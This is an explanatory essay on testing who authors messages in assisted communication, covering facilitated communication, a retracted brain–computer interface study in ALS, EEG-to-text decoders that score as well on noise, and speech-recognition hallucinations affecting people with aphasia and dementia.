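Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues fitted nine experienced letter-board users with cameras that recorded where they looked (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020, *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*). The users pointed to about one letter a second, rarely misspelled anything, and usually looked at the next letter about half a second after pointing to the last. They paused between words and moved faster through common pairs of letters, as ordinary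 typists do. In a summary, the Jaswal Lab argues that someone waiting for a subtle signal to show which of 26 letters to point to would be slower and make more mistakes.

These nine users clearly knew where the letters were and looked before they pointed, whereas the Finnish pupils hardly looked at their keyboards. That counts in the users' favour. But pauses between words would also appear if the helper were composing the sentence and a well-practised user were following along. An experiment could test whether cues can work at one letter a second, but this one did not. It also did not include a test in which the nine users were shown a picture while their helpers were outside, which would have taken a few more minutes.

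In 2024 Jaswal's group tested spelling without a helper's board. In the test, 31 non-speaking autistic people tapped letters as they pulsed on a screen. Sixteen were faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard than when the sequence was meaningless, so they apparently knew which letters were coming. In *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, a set of questions and answers from his lab, Jaswal insists that the study wasn't meant to authenticate any method of communication. In a reply, *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, critics ask why he didn't test whether people could put the word "dog" on a picture of a dog. That would have been easier to interpret. Still, people who can anticipate the spelling of a sentence have a skill worth building on, and the obvious next step is to teach them to type with nobody holding the board.

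### Objections to the test

In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) call for more research, but write that "more message passing studies are not what we have in mind". Barry Prizant, a speech-language pathologist who first encountered FC in 1991, slowly came to accept assisted typing, as the title of *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance* (Prizant, 2026) suggests.

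Advocates say that message-passing tests are unethical and make people anxious, and that anxious people fail. Biklen argues that users may have trouble finding a particular word on demand. Jaswal points to the work of the linguist William Labov, who showed in the 1960s and 1970s that Black American children who did badly on standard language tests were highly competent when tested in ways that suited them. A test that seems simple to a psychologist may be strange and difficult for somebody who has never been able to converse.

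All this could explain a low score, but not why the pair types the name of the helper's picture. Nerves and word-finding trouble should also have hurt the Finnish children when their helpers knew the answer, yet they did well then, in the same room with the same therapist. When the children were asked to describe pictures, any reasonable account of the scene was accepted, and they still did no better. The helpers in the Finnish picture-naming task had been given pictures of their own and didn't know that the children's were different, so they had no particular reason to feel unsure and give worse support, as helpers might when they know they don't have the answer.

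The ethical objection is stronger, because nobody should put a frightened person through a test just to settle an argument. The Finnish researchers stopped sessions when a child or helper seemed uncomfortable. But using untested messages to decide where someone lives, or whether a parent goes to prison, is surely worse than asking someone to look at pictures for a few minutes.

The title of a second 2026 paper by Jaswal's group, *Independent typers exist*, is true and important. When somebody types alone, with no one holding the board or their arm, their words are their own. But this doesn't show that their words were their own when a helper was involved, or that the help taught them to type. One Finnish boy began to read and write a little after about a year of FC, but Saloviita and colleagues couldn't say whether FC contributed. Using FC with a helper whose eyes were closed, he couldn't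 produce a single letter of his name, though he could write it correctly with a pen.

David Amaral, the journal editor who asked for the January paper, thinks both sides have become too dogmatic. He suspects that assisted methods help some people, especially those who go on to type independently, and he calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy" if researchers test enough people to see whom it works for. Such testing would be a better use of the next few years than another eye-tracking study, and it would give users who passed the best possible evidence against anyone who doubted them.

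### Presuming competence

A moral argument that supporters call *presuming competence* underlies the dispute. They argue that nobody can directly see what a non-speaking person understands, and that treating an intelligent person as if they had no thoughts does terrible harm. So others should assume that the person can think, learn and communicate unless there is good evidence against it. Some supporters also accuse critics of FC of presuming incompetence.

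The first part is a sensible rule for how to treat people, and Aura Kagan's training for conversation partners is based on much the same attitude. But an assumption about a person's mind doesn't show who wrote a sentence. A facilitator can believe that a girl is brilliant and still be the one typing. If the girl is brilliant, it matters even more that nobody else's words are attributed to her.

The accusation doesn't fit the O.D. Heck researchers either. They thought reliable typing would let people exercise their rights over where they lived and what treatment they received. For the same reason, they warned that treating messages influenced by the facilitator as a client's preferences "undermines person-centered planning".

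### What carries over to cognitive decline

Most of this research concerns people who never had conventional speech or writing, whereas people with aphasia or dementia usually had both for decades. A typed sentence is therefore less surprising from a retired lawyer with one of these conditions than from a child who has never shown any sign of reading. For some people with aphasia, tests that need no language also provide good evidence of an intact mind. The Finnish schools believed in their pupils' hidden intelligence because of the facilitated typing itself.

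People with acquired impairments also tend to contribute more. Chil rejected his family's wrong guesses without anyone touching him, so his "no" was clearly his own. The failure rates from FC would be a poor guide to how often a wife misunderstands a husband like Chil. They apply more closely to somebody like Houben, who could do nothing reliably without the helper, or to a person with very advanced dementia whose carer interprets every glance.

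The psychology of the helper does carry over. The people who credited a silent partner with their own answers were healthy students, and they would presumably do the same with a grandmother. Touch made only a modest difference, so a daughter who "just knows" what her mother is trying to say could be making the same mistake without touching her. Neither her sincerity nor her feeling that the thought came from her mother would be evidence against this.

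The message-passing test needs some changes for people with memory problems. Someone with Alzheimer's may forget a picture before the helper is called back in, and then a wrong answer isn't evidence about the helper. A researcher could show Elsie a picture of a cup while her carer is outside, and separately show the carer a picture of a hat. The two would then try to work out together what Elsie saw. Afterwards, with the carer gone again, the researcher would lay out four pictures and ask Elsie to point to hers. If she repeatedly picks the cup but the carer keeps reporting something else, the message isn't getting from her to the carer. If she can't pick it out, she may have forgotten it or may not have understood the question. But if the carer keeps reporting a hat, the carer is supplying the answer, whatever Elsie remembers.

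## Reading messages from brain signals

Rom Houben's facilitator could write his messages because the facilitator moved his finger. With a brain–computer interface, sensors record brain activity and software turns the recording into a yes, a letter or a whole sentence, so nobody has to move the person's finger. But researchers still decide which recordings count, relatives may still judge whether an answer sounds right, and some of the software can write a plausible sentence without any brain signals.

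### Yes and no from blood oxygen

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and the eye muscles are usually the last to stop working. Doctors describe patients as *locked in* when they can still move their eyes but little else. Patients who lose even their eye movements are *completely locked in* and have no way to answer a question.

In *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (2017), Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues reported yes/no answers from four people with advanced ALS, two completely locked in and two nearly so. One of the four, a 68-year-old woman, had not communicated with anyone since 2010. The senior researcher was Niels Birbaumer of the University of Tübingen, who had worked on the problem since the 1990s.

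The team shone near-infrared light through the skull to measure how much oxygen the blood beneath was carrying. Eight light sources and eight detectors gave 20 measurement channels. In each session the patient heard 20 statements in the recorded voice of a relative or carer, ten true and ten false, such as "You were born in Berlin" and "You were born in Paris". After each statement, the patient thought "ja" or "nein" for 15 seconds. A classifier, a program that learns to sort measurements into groups, then found the boundary that best separated the oxygen changes after true statements from those after false ones.

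After several successful sessions, the computer began reporting how it had classified each new answer. The team then moved on to open statements, such as "You have back pain", which only the patient could answer.

Statements with known answers are a proper check. The family knew where the patient was born, the classifier had to identify new answers from the oxygen signal, and a patient or program that always answered yes would score 50%. The paper reported an accuracy of over 70% for the later sessions, in which the computer announced how it had classified the answers.

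| Patient | Days above the chance threshold | Statements above the threshold | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 of 4 | 120 of 200 | 78.6% |
| G | 4 of 5 | 80 of 160 | 78.8% |
| B | 2 of 2 | 120 of 120 | 75.8% |
| W | 1 of 3 | 20 of 80 | 70.0% |

The last column averages only the sessions that passed the threshold, which was as high as 70%, so it leaves out 220 of the 560 statements. Selecting sessions this way can make even random guessing look accurate. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 statements would get at least 14 right in about 6% of sessions and average 72% across those sessions. The patients passed far more often than 6% of the time, which is better evidence than the averages, provided the researchers counted every session.

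The figures for F, G and B also include open statements, for which the team did not know the correct answers. The team judged those answers by whether they were plausible (such as reporting pain when there was an open wound), stayed the same over time, seemed right to relatives and carers, and fitted the patient's other answers. The family's prior expectations can therefore again influence which answers count as correct. A husband who believes that his wife still enjoys life will accept a yes to "I love to live", whatever produced it.

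Chaudhary and colleagues considered an answer reliable enough if the patient gave it seven times out of ten when questioned repeatedly over a long period. But a coin tossed ten times has about a one-in-three chance of landing on the same side at least seven times. The classifier repeatedly returned yes for all three patients who heard open statements about their quality of life, and the team concluded that these patients had a positive attitude to life. That may well be true, since larger studies of people with ALS have found the same, but a classifier that leaned towards yes would have produced the same answers.

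An accuracy of 70% is too low for ordinary spelling. Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary (2018), in *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems*, proposed having a neural network guess the patient's statement from a series of yes/no answers instead. This resembles the Twenty Questions that Chil's family played, but at 70% accuracy each answer carries about 12% of the information in a perfect one. Twenty such answers carry about as much information as 2.4 perfect ones, enough to choose among roughly five equally likely messages, compared with about a million for twenty perfect answers. The rest of the information would have to come from the network's prior estimates of what patients are likely to say.

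### The reanalysis and the retraction

Martin Spüler, then a postdoctoral researcher in informatics at Tübingen, reanalysed the published data and could not reproduce the findings. Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* explains his main statistical objection to the claim that blood oxygen differed between yes and no. According to Spüler, the team had averaged each channel over all trials and sessions, then compared the averages as if the 20 channels were independent evidence, although they rose and fell together. This is like hanging 20 thermometers in one room on a warm Monday and a cool Tuesday, then concluding from their close agreement that Mondays are warmer than Tuesdays.

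Replying to Spüler's commentary, Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer (2019) called his claim unfounded and argued that each channel had its own series of measurements. That doesn't answer the objection if the 20 series are nearly the same. Discover judged the reply very weak, but also found the original paper too confusing to tell exactly which analysis the team had done.

The two sides also disagreed about how well the classifier worked. In *Thought-based interaction*, a primer commissioned by the journal, Scherer thought one likely reason was that the two sides had chosen a classifier setting differently. He also used a higher accuracy threshold than the 2017 paper, writing that with only ten statements of each kind, accuracy below 80% is likely to be random.

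The official investigations focused on which data existed and which the team had used. In September 2019 the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, found that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct. DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) lists three misrepresentations in the 2017 paper and a later paper. The researchers had not filmed every examination, although the 2017 paper said they had. They had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and they had left out a lot of data without saying so clearly. Tübingen's inquiry found that the paper reported 12 days of results for one patient, when the university could obtain data for only eight.

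This undermines the best evidence in the table, because the share of sessions above the threshold means little if some sessions are missing. The paper had said that the team eliminated no sessions.

The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper that December. The authors declined to sign the notice, *Retraction* (2019), and stood by their data, analyses and conclusions. In Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research*, Birbaumer accepts that he failed to refute the allegations, but says that filming often had to stop for patients' immediate needs, such as clearing saliva. According to the 2017 paper, sessions were extremely rarely interrupted for this reason.

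Neither the DFG nor the university ruled on whether the method works. Birbaumer sued, and the DFG announced a settlement that would end his sanctions on 1 January 2023 (DFG, 2022). Both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures, and the court made no final finding on the alleged misconduct. Birbaumer had already told a reporter that he had won the case, which the DFG denied.

*Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* provides better evidence than the retracted study that completely locked-in people can communicate. Another team followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months as they controlled a system through their brains' responses to flickering coloured lights. One of them became completely locked in, continued to operate the system with high accuracy and used it to answer yes/no questions. This evidence comes from only one patient.

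### One letter a minute

While the DFG was considering the settlement, Birbaumer's team published *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022). It describes a man in his thirties with ALS who had used eye movements to consent to surgery while he still could. Surgeons put two 64-electrode arrays into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

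For almost three months, the team could not establish communication. Asking him to imagine moving his hands, feet or tongue produced no consistent response. On day 86 they began turning the firing rate of nerve cells near a few electrodes into a tone he could hear rise and fall. He learned to raise it for yes and lower it for no. To check his control, the team had the computer play a high or low target tone for him to match. In the blocks before spelling, he succeeded in 4,936 of 5,700 trials, or 86.6%, whereas random choices would have matched about half.

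A synthetic voice then read out groups of letters, followed by single letters, and he accepted or rejected each. On his first three days he correctly spelled his own name, his son's and his wife's. The experimenters could have known those names, but they couldn't raise or lower the tone for him. Later he asked for goulash soup, gel for his eyes, and an album by the band Tool, played loud. He asked his four-year-old son to watch *Robin Hood* with him.

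In his intelligible sessions he averaged about one character a minute. On 63 of the 107 days when he tried to spell, he produced nothing intelligible. Three of the researchers rated intelligibility, and the family or an experimenter agreed on the meaning of misspelled words, which left some room for over-interpretation. But "und jetwzt ein bier" is easy to understand despite the misspelling, and random selections would almost never produce a word like "gulaschsuppe".

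The failed days are also somewhat reassuring. The speller did not tidy his letters into proper sentences, so everyone could see when the signal failed. An independent group could strengthen the evidence by playing a word to such a patient through headphones, so that nobody else hears it, and then asking him to spell it, which would take about five minutes for a five-letter word.

### Giving the decoder the answers

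Because brain surgery is risky, many researchers would rather decode language from an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues re-examined a prominent design by Wang and Ji. Its data came from people who read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while wearing EEG sensors. One part of the model converts the EEG recorded for each word into a list of numbers, and a language model already trained on ordinary text turns those numbers into a sentence.

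A language model of this kind chooses each word based on those before it. With *teacher forcing*, researchers replace the model's last word with the correct one before it produces the next. This speeds up training, but in a test it reveals much of the answer. Suppose the correct sentence is "The nurse closed the window". Before producing the last word, the model has received "The nurse closed the", so it could guess "window" or "door" without any brain data. A paralysed user can't supply the correct previous words, since those are what he is trying to say.

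Jo and colleagues trained the model on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. The table gives one set of results as BLEU-1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of the model's words that also appear in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score with teacher forcing | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
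| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The first row is the normal way to use the model. In the second, the researchers removed the brain data after training. If the model had learned to extract words from EEG, its score should have dropped, but the score didn't drop. The model in the third row was trained without EEG and did no worse when given some. The model in the last row had no brain data at any stage and scored highest, though by a trivial margin. Teacher forcing, by contrast, nearly tripled every score.

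The sample outputs are worse than one would expect from the scores. One participant read a review that called a film not particularly good, but not monstrous either. With teacher forcing, the model produced the same jumble of words from EEG as from noise, including "good", "but" and "one" in the right places. Without it, the output from EEG was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the output from noise was about a man who had studied political science at the University of Virginia. Both are obviously wrong to anyone who has the review, but a family at a bedside would have no text to check against and might believe that the patient was thinking about a politician.

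Results were similar for two other language models. One of them, T5, scored about a point higher on EEG than on noise when it was trained on EEG and tested without teacher forcing. That difference could reflect some real signal, but one far too weak to use for communication.

Like a message-passing test, this noise-input test checks whether the output depends on the person's message. At O.D. Heck, researchers hid the picture from the facilitators, and the correct answers disappeared. Jo and colleagues instead removed the person's input and kept the helper, here the language model, and the text got no worse. If the message had come from the person, removing their input should have ruined the text.

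Doing better on EEG than on noise would still be fairly weak evidence, because random numbers differ from EEG in many ways unrelated to language. A stricter test would give the decoder a real recording of the same person reading a different sentence, which corresponds to showing the facilitator and the user different pictures. If the decoder produced the sentence the person was reading in that recording, it would have got the message from the EEG.

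### The July 2026 benchmark

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise comparison with eight models. On the older reading data, they could not statistically distinguish the models' scores on EEG from their scores on noise. They attribute this result to the data, because EEG changes from day to day even when someone thinks of the same sentence, and the older datasets did not have people repeat sentences across sessions.

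The researchers therefore recorded people's EEG over eight days with a 128-electrode cap. Participants read sentences word by word, then silently recalled them, repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times. They trained a separate model for each person and tested it on different sessions. This time EEG did better than noise with all eight models.

But Zhang and colleagues had also changed what they scored. Each model produced an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, and they measured how closely it matched the embedding of the correct sentence. With 1 as a perfect match, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and from 0.01 to 0.07 for noise. When they scored written text instead, the models relied more on the language model and the difference between EEG and noise was less clear.

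These results are decent evidence that EEG contains some information about language, but they don't show that anyone can read a new message from it. Participants repeated the same sentences across sessions, so a model might have done well partly by recognising sentences from its training data. The researchers also compared the recordings and found that the sentence a person was thinking of had only a small effect compared with who the person was and when the recording took place.

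### Implants that decode speech

Electrodes inside the skull pick up a much clearer signal. With a typical speech implant, a paralysed person tries to talk, and software decodes the brain activity that would normally control the mouth and throat. A language model helps turn the result into words. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes how Card and colleagues implanted electrodes in a person with ALS and decoded attempted speech with high accuracy over more than eight months of home use. The participant could hold conversations at their own pace. Zhang and colleagues, who want an alternative to surgery, acknowledge that the systems usable in practice so far are invasive.

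Researchers can measure a decoder's accuracy by having the user copy sentences. A sentence appears on a screen, the user tries to say it, and the decoder, which has not received the sentence, produces its own version. Anyone can compare the two. A decoder that passes this test must be getting information from the user.

A decoder that gets 99% of words right will still get at least one word wrong in about 10% of ten-word sentences, if its errors are independent. Ordinary test sentences are also easier for the language model to predict. Researchers could include some unlikely sentences, and run the same language model on noise to measure how well it scores without brain signals.

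In free conversation, there is no set sentence on the screen to compare the output with, so nobody can calculate the accuracy directly. Suppose a user tries to say "Call my sitter". The brain signal favours "sitter" over "sister" by ten to one, but the language model rates "Call my sister" as thirty times more likely. Combining these odds favours "sister" by three to one, so the system displays "Call my sister". The language model has done what the wife did when she heard "walk dog", and the wrong sentence looks just as certain as a correct one.

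Removing the language model would be a poor solution, because it also corrects many near misses that would otherwise make conversation slow and tiring. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness to the neural evidence. They warn that the language model may dominate when a system decodes something as abstract as meaning, and they suggest having decoders estimate their own uncertainty. A screen that offered both "sister" and "sitter" would let the user choose, much as Ruth's written lists did for Tom.

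Only the user knows that "sister" is wrong, so he needs to see or hear the sentence before anyone acts on it and have a reliable way to reject it. If he can still move his eyes or a finger, he should use that movement, because the decoder could also misread his objection. The man who spelled by tone could object only through his speller. It had a delete option, but on day 295 he spelled out that he needed to "save edit and delete whole phrases".

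Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, similarly treat accuracy, feedback and user control as necessary for communication. They cite new work by Card and colleagues when discussing the demands of sustained use, including stable recordings and manageable recalibration. Correction is also worth measuring. After a conversation, researchers could review the transcript with the user and ask which sentences were wrong. If they counted only the errors the user corrected at the time, they would miss those the user let pass because fixing them was too much trouble. Implant users who let a chatbot draft replies have even more to check.

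This kind of checking suits people with ALS whose language and thinking are largely intact. Someone with aphasia may not be able to read the sentence well enough to notice a wrong word. He may also have trouble finding the words themselves, before any signal reaches the muscles. If he can find only the words "walk dog", a perfect decoder will produce only those words, and his wife will still have to ask who is supposed to walk the dog.

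## Speech recognition that invents sentences

When a speech implant displays "sister" after its user tried to say "sitter", its language model's prediction has outweighed a weak signal. Ordinary speech recognition can make the same kind of error, and far more people use it. Aphasia often affects writing and typing too, so people with aphasia may depend on speech recognition more than most. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) surveyed seven people with aphasia, and five used speech recognition often or frequently.

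Some recognition errors are easy to repair. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence", which a reader can work out was "orchestra violins". A *hallucinated transcript* is text that corresponds to nothing in the audio, and a reader without the recording may have no way to tell that nobody said it.

### How a pause becomes a sentence

Most of the research concerns Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Its encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers. Its decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and what it has already written. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts, so it learned both which words go with which sounds and which words tend to follow one another.

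Knowing which words usually come next helps when somebody mumbles. During a pause, however, the sound favours no words over any others, so the decoder can use only its predictions of which words are likely. If the husband in the dog example produced pure noise, his wife would have the same problem, but she could say that she hadn't heard anything. Whisper can leave a stretch blank too, but it transcribed a recording of a rooster as "i'm the best" in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026). The paper explains that the decoder that writes the text also estimates the probability that nobody is speaking, and that by default Whisper discards the text only if that estimate exceeds 60%.

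Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran about 300,000 recordings without speech through a later version, Whisper large-v3, which wrote words for 40% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these inventions and "thanks for watching" another tenth, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. Cutting a recording to a different length usually changed what Whisper wrote, so the text did not depend only on the kind of sound.

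### Running the same recording twice

Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper in April and May 2023 on 13,140 short recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews. People with aphasia made 5,335 of the recordings, and people without it made the rest. The researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice because they had noticed that invented text often changes from one run to the next, while accurate text stays the same. They selected recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than had been spoken, then checked these by hand.

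One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper transcribed most of this roughly correctly, then added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In May, it instead added something about dipping sticks in egg wash.

The researchers confirmed that Whisper had invented text in 187 recordings, 1.7% of those from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others, a modest but statistically significant difference. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful, such as violence, a made-up relative or a made-up illness. The label is broad, since it also covers "Thank you for watching!". But when one speaker described a girl asking her father to rescue a cat, Whisper added that other people had sat next to her and fondled her. Facilitated communication has already led to false accusations, and a social worker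 might treat that sentence as a report of abuse.

Pauses explain part of the difference between the groups. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. A larger share of silence predicted more inventions even after the researchers allowed for age, the number of words and other factors. Their model implies that going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. This effect is too weak to identify the bad transcripts, since among people with aphasia, the recordings that led to inventions were 42% silence and the rest were 41%.

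This repeated-run check undercounts, because it misses any invention that comes out the same both times. Whisper falls back on stock phrases such as "thank you", so this could happen fairly often. A recogniser set to give identical output on every run would pass the check however much it invented. Koenecke and colleagues also left out text in other languages, some of which Whisper had made up.

OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When the researchers ran the 187 recordings again that December, only 12 still produced invented text, 9 of them from people with aphasia. The same recordings had produced invented text in 312 of 374 earlier runs, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The 1.7% figure is therefore out of date as a rate for Whisper today.

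### Six services and five types of aphasia

Mei and colleagues published their audit in June 2026, but they collected the transcripts in October 2023, before that update. They compared services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI, again using AphasiaBank. Their main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The table shows the average rate across the six services.

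| Speakers | People | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic aphasia (mainly trouble finding words) | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction aphasia (mainly trouble repeating words) | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's aphasia | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global aphasia | 12 | 30.5% |

An overall figure for "people with aphasia" would hide most of this. It could also lead someone to choose the wrong product, because Whisper came third of the six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia.

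The researchers found hallucinated text in 56 recordings, 53 of them of people with aphasia. All of it came from Whisper. Most of the inventions were easy to spot, since 35 were in a foreign language and 16 were video captions or website text. Only two plausibly continued the speaker's sentence. The researchers may have missed others like these, because they checked by hand only the transcripts with the worst scores, and a few plausible extra words in a long recording would barely change its score.

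In a February 2024 follow-up, the researchers cut recordings off mid-sentence. Whisper then invented text significantly more often, typically a word or two that seemed to finish what the person had been saying. Speech recognition software can also cut a speaker off this way if it treats a long pause as the end of a sentence. Microsoft's default setting stopped early at such pauses, so the researchers had to use a different one.

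### What newer systems do

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's Whisper and three recognisers from Nvidia on recordings of company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in between 21% and 44% of clips, so Koenecke and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination was specific to OpenAI no longer holds. The rates in everyday use would be much lower, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. The speakers had no known impairment.

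The most frequent inventions included "yes" and "okay", which could do more harm than a stray "thanks for watching". Suppose a voice assistant asks Elsie whether she wants lunch in her room, and she is still thinking about it. If the recogniser writes "yes" during the silence, the assistant receives a confirmation she never gave.

An invented sentence can also contradict the speaker yet fit the question so well that nobody reading the transcript would have a reason to doubt it. For *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025), ten older Dutch adults talked to a chatbot about health and quality of life, each pretending to be someone their own age. The best recogniser got only 6% of the words wrong, but a smaller version of Whisper transcribed the Dutch for "again too complicated" as "yes it is very well".

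Tests on impaired speech still show higher error rates:

- *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) reports a comparison of four recognisers on aphasic speech by Kollapally and Akers (2025). The best had a median word error rate of about 21%, and all four under-represented verbs. A recogniser that drops the verb from "walk dog" leaves out most of the request.
- In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), which used German recordings, all three recognisers made more errors with mild cognitive impairment than with healthy speakers, and more again with dementia.
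- Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, used recordings of 83 older Americans reading Alexa commands aloud. The word error rate was roughly 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for healthy speakers, though mild impairment made no clear difference. They used two smaller versions of Whisper, and the larger of the two narrowed the gap.

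Reading a command is easier than finding one's own words, so Cohn and colleagues' results probably understate the difficulty of ordinary conversation.

Newer speech models take in audio and answer it without a separate recogniser. Most of the evidence on these models comes from people with dysarthria, who have trouble controlling the muscles of speech but may have no trouble with language. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), GPT-4o got about 1% of words wrong for people with mild dysarthria and about 60% wrong for a group whose dysarthria was much more severe.

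*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) found that telling models about the speaker's condition made some of them worse. With Voxtral-Small, the share of transcripts in which errors outnumbered the words spoken rose from 2.6% to 8.3%. Some outputs repeated stumbles mentioned in the description, whether or not the speaker had made them. A carer who has just read a patient's file can make a similar mistake.

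These models also handle silence badly. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) found that GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice responded at almost every pause in ordinary conversations. In one example, *HalluAudio* (2026) asked models what the speaker was saying in a recording with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview answered with a remark about tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie." People with aphasia pause for longer than the speakers in the first study, so the models would presumably interrupt them more often and respond to more things they hadn't said.

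### Removing words and adding them

Some people with aphasia prefer a transcript that leaves out part of what they said. When Mei and colleagues asked people with aphasia which kind of transcript they preferred, all six who answered chose the most heavily cleaned version, which removed fillers, broken-off words and repetitions. It turned a sentence much like "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball" into "He wanted to, they were having a ball". The six strongly agreed that this version came closest to what they had meant to say.

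The sample is small, with six people from one Boston group, and people who can complete an online survey probably have milder aphasia. But all six gave the same answer, and they know better than any researcher what they intend when they speak. Their answer also fits the difference between what people mean to say and what they actually say, since people don't intend to say "um". A transcript that preserves every stumble can make a competent speaker look confused, and a busy reader may then stop looking for the speaker's point.

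Their preference also affects how researchers should score recognisers. On aphasic speech, Whisper's average word error rate was 57% when the correct transcript included everything the person uttered, and 23% when the researchers removed fillers, fragments and repetitions from both that transcript and Whisper's. Amazon's service did worse than Whisper when these were included and better when they were removed.

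None of this supports adding content. The researchers also showed participants examples of hallucinated text, and all of them found it concerning. There is a simple way to tell cleaning from invention, which is to check that every word in the cleaned version occurs in the recording, in the same order. The sentence about having a ball passes, and the mixing bowl fails. (So does any tool that expands fragments into full sentences, which is why such tools need checks of their own.)

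Removing words can still destroy meaning. When the Finnish woman said "Bible", "pi-" and "history", the fragment "pi-" gave her husband good evidence that she meant "Bible study group". A recogniser that deletes fragments would have removed it. Chil's "No no" may have meant something different from his "no". If somebody who mixes up yes and no says "yes, no", software that tidies up self-corrections has to choose which word to keep.

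Some uses need a verbatim transcript, including hesitations and false starts. In diagnosis, hesitations are part of the evidence. *CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) cites earlier work that distinguished four types of aphasia fairly well from the timing of speech alone. In therapy, a record of false starts can show whether someone is improving, and some of the people Mei and colleagues spoke to wanted one for that reason. In law, Koenecke and colleagues point out that a transcript of a trial or a prison phone call may affect someone's liberty. Invented words are the worst danger there, but a court might also need to know that a witness hesitated before saying a name.

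People can choose a verbatim or a cleaned transcript depending on the purpose. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current dictation systems and found two, from Google and ElevenLabs, that write every word by default and offer cleaning as an option. A member of the research team read out prepared messages, so the researchers knew both the intended message and the words actually spoken. In a quiet room, cleaning cut the error rate of Google's system, measured against the intended messages, from 6.9% to 3.9%. The speaker had no impairment, and people with aphasia don't normally speak from a script that researchers can compare with the transcript. Researchers could instead ask them to retell a film clip, as Carragher and colleagues did with couples.

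### Fixing the recogniser

Removing silence before the audio reaches the recogniser can prevent most inventions, but it can also remove speech. Barański and colleagues (2025) added noise to recordings of speech and found inventions in 21.3% of Whisper's transcripts. The Silero silence detector reduced this to 0.2%. But when Mansoor and colleagues put the same kind of detector in front of Whisper and tested it on whispered speech, the word error rate rose from 10.1% to 51.4% because the detector discarded speech it had classed as silence. Cohn and colleagues found that people with dementia spoke more quietly than healthy people of similar background. A strict detector could stop the recogniser from inventing words for them but delete what they actually said, and someone reading an empty transcript could not tell that the person had spoken.

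Another approach deletes stock phrases such as "thanks for watching" from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues reported that this left no inventions, but they had counted only repeated loops and phrases on their own list, so deleting both guaranteed a count of zero. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tried a similar list on recordings without speech, the share that produced text fell only from 44% to 39%. A list also can't safely include "yes", because people do say it.

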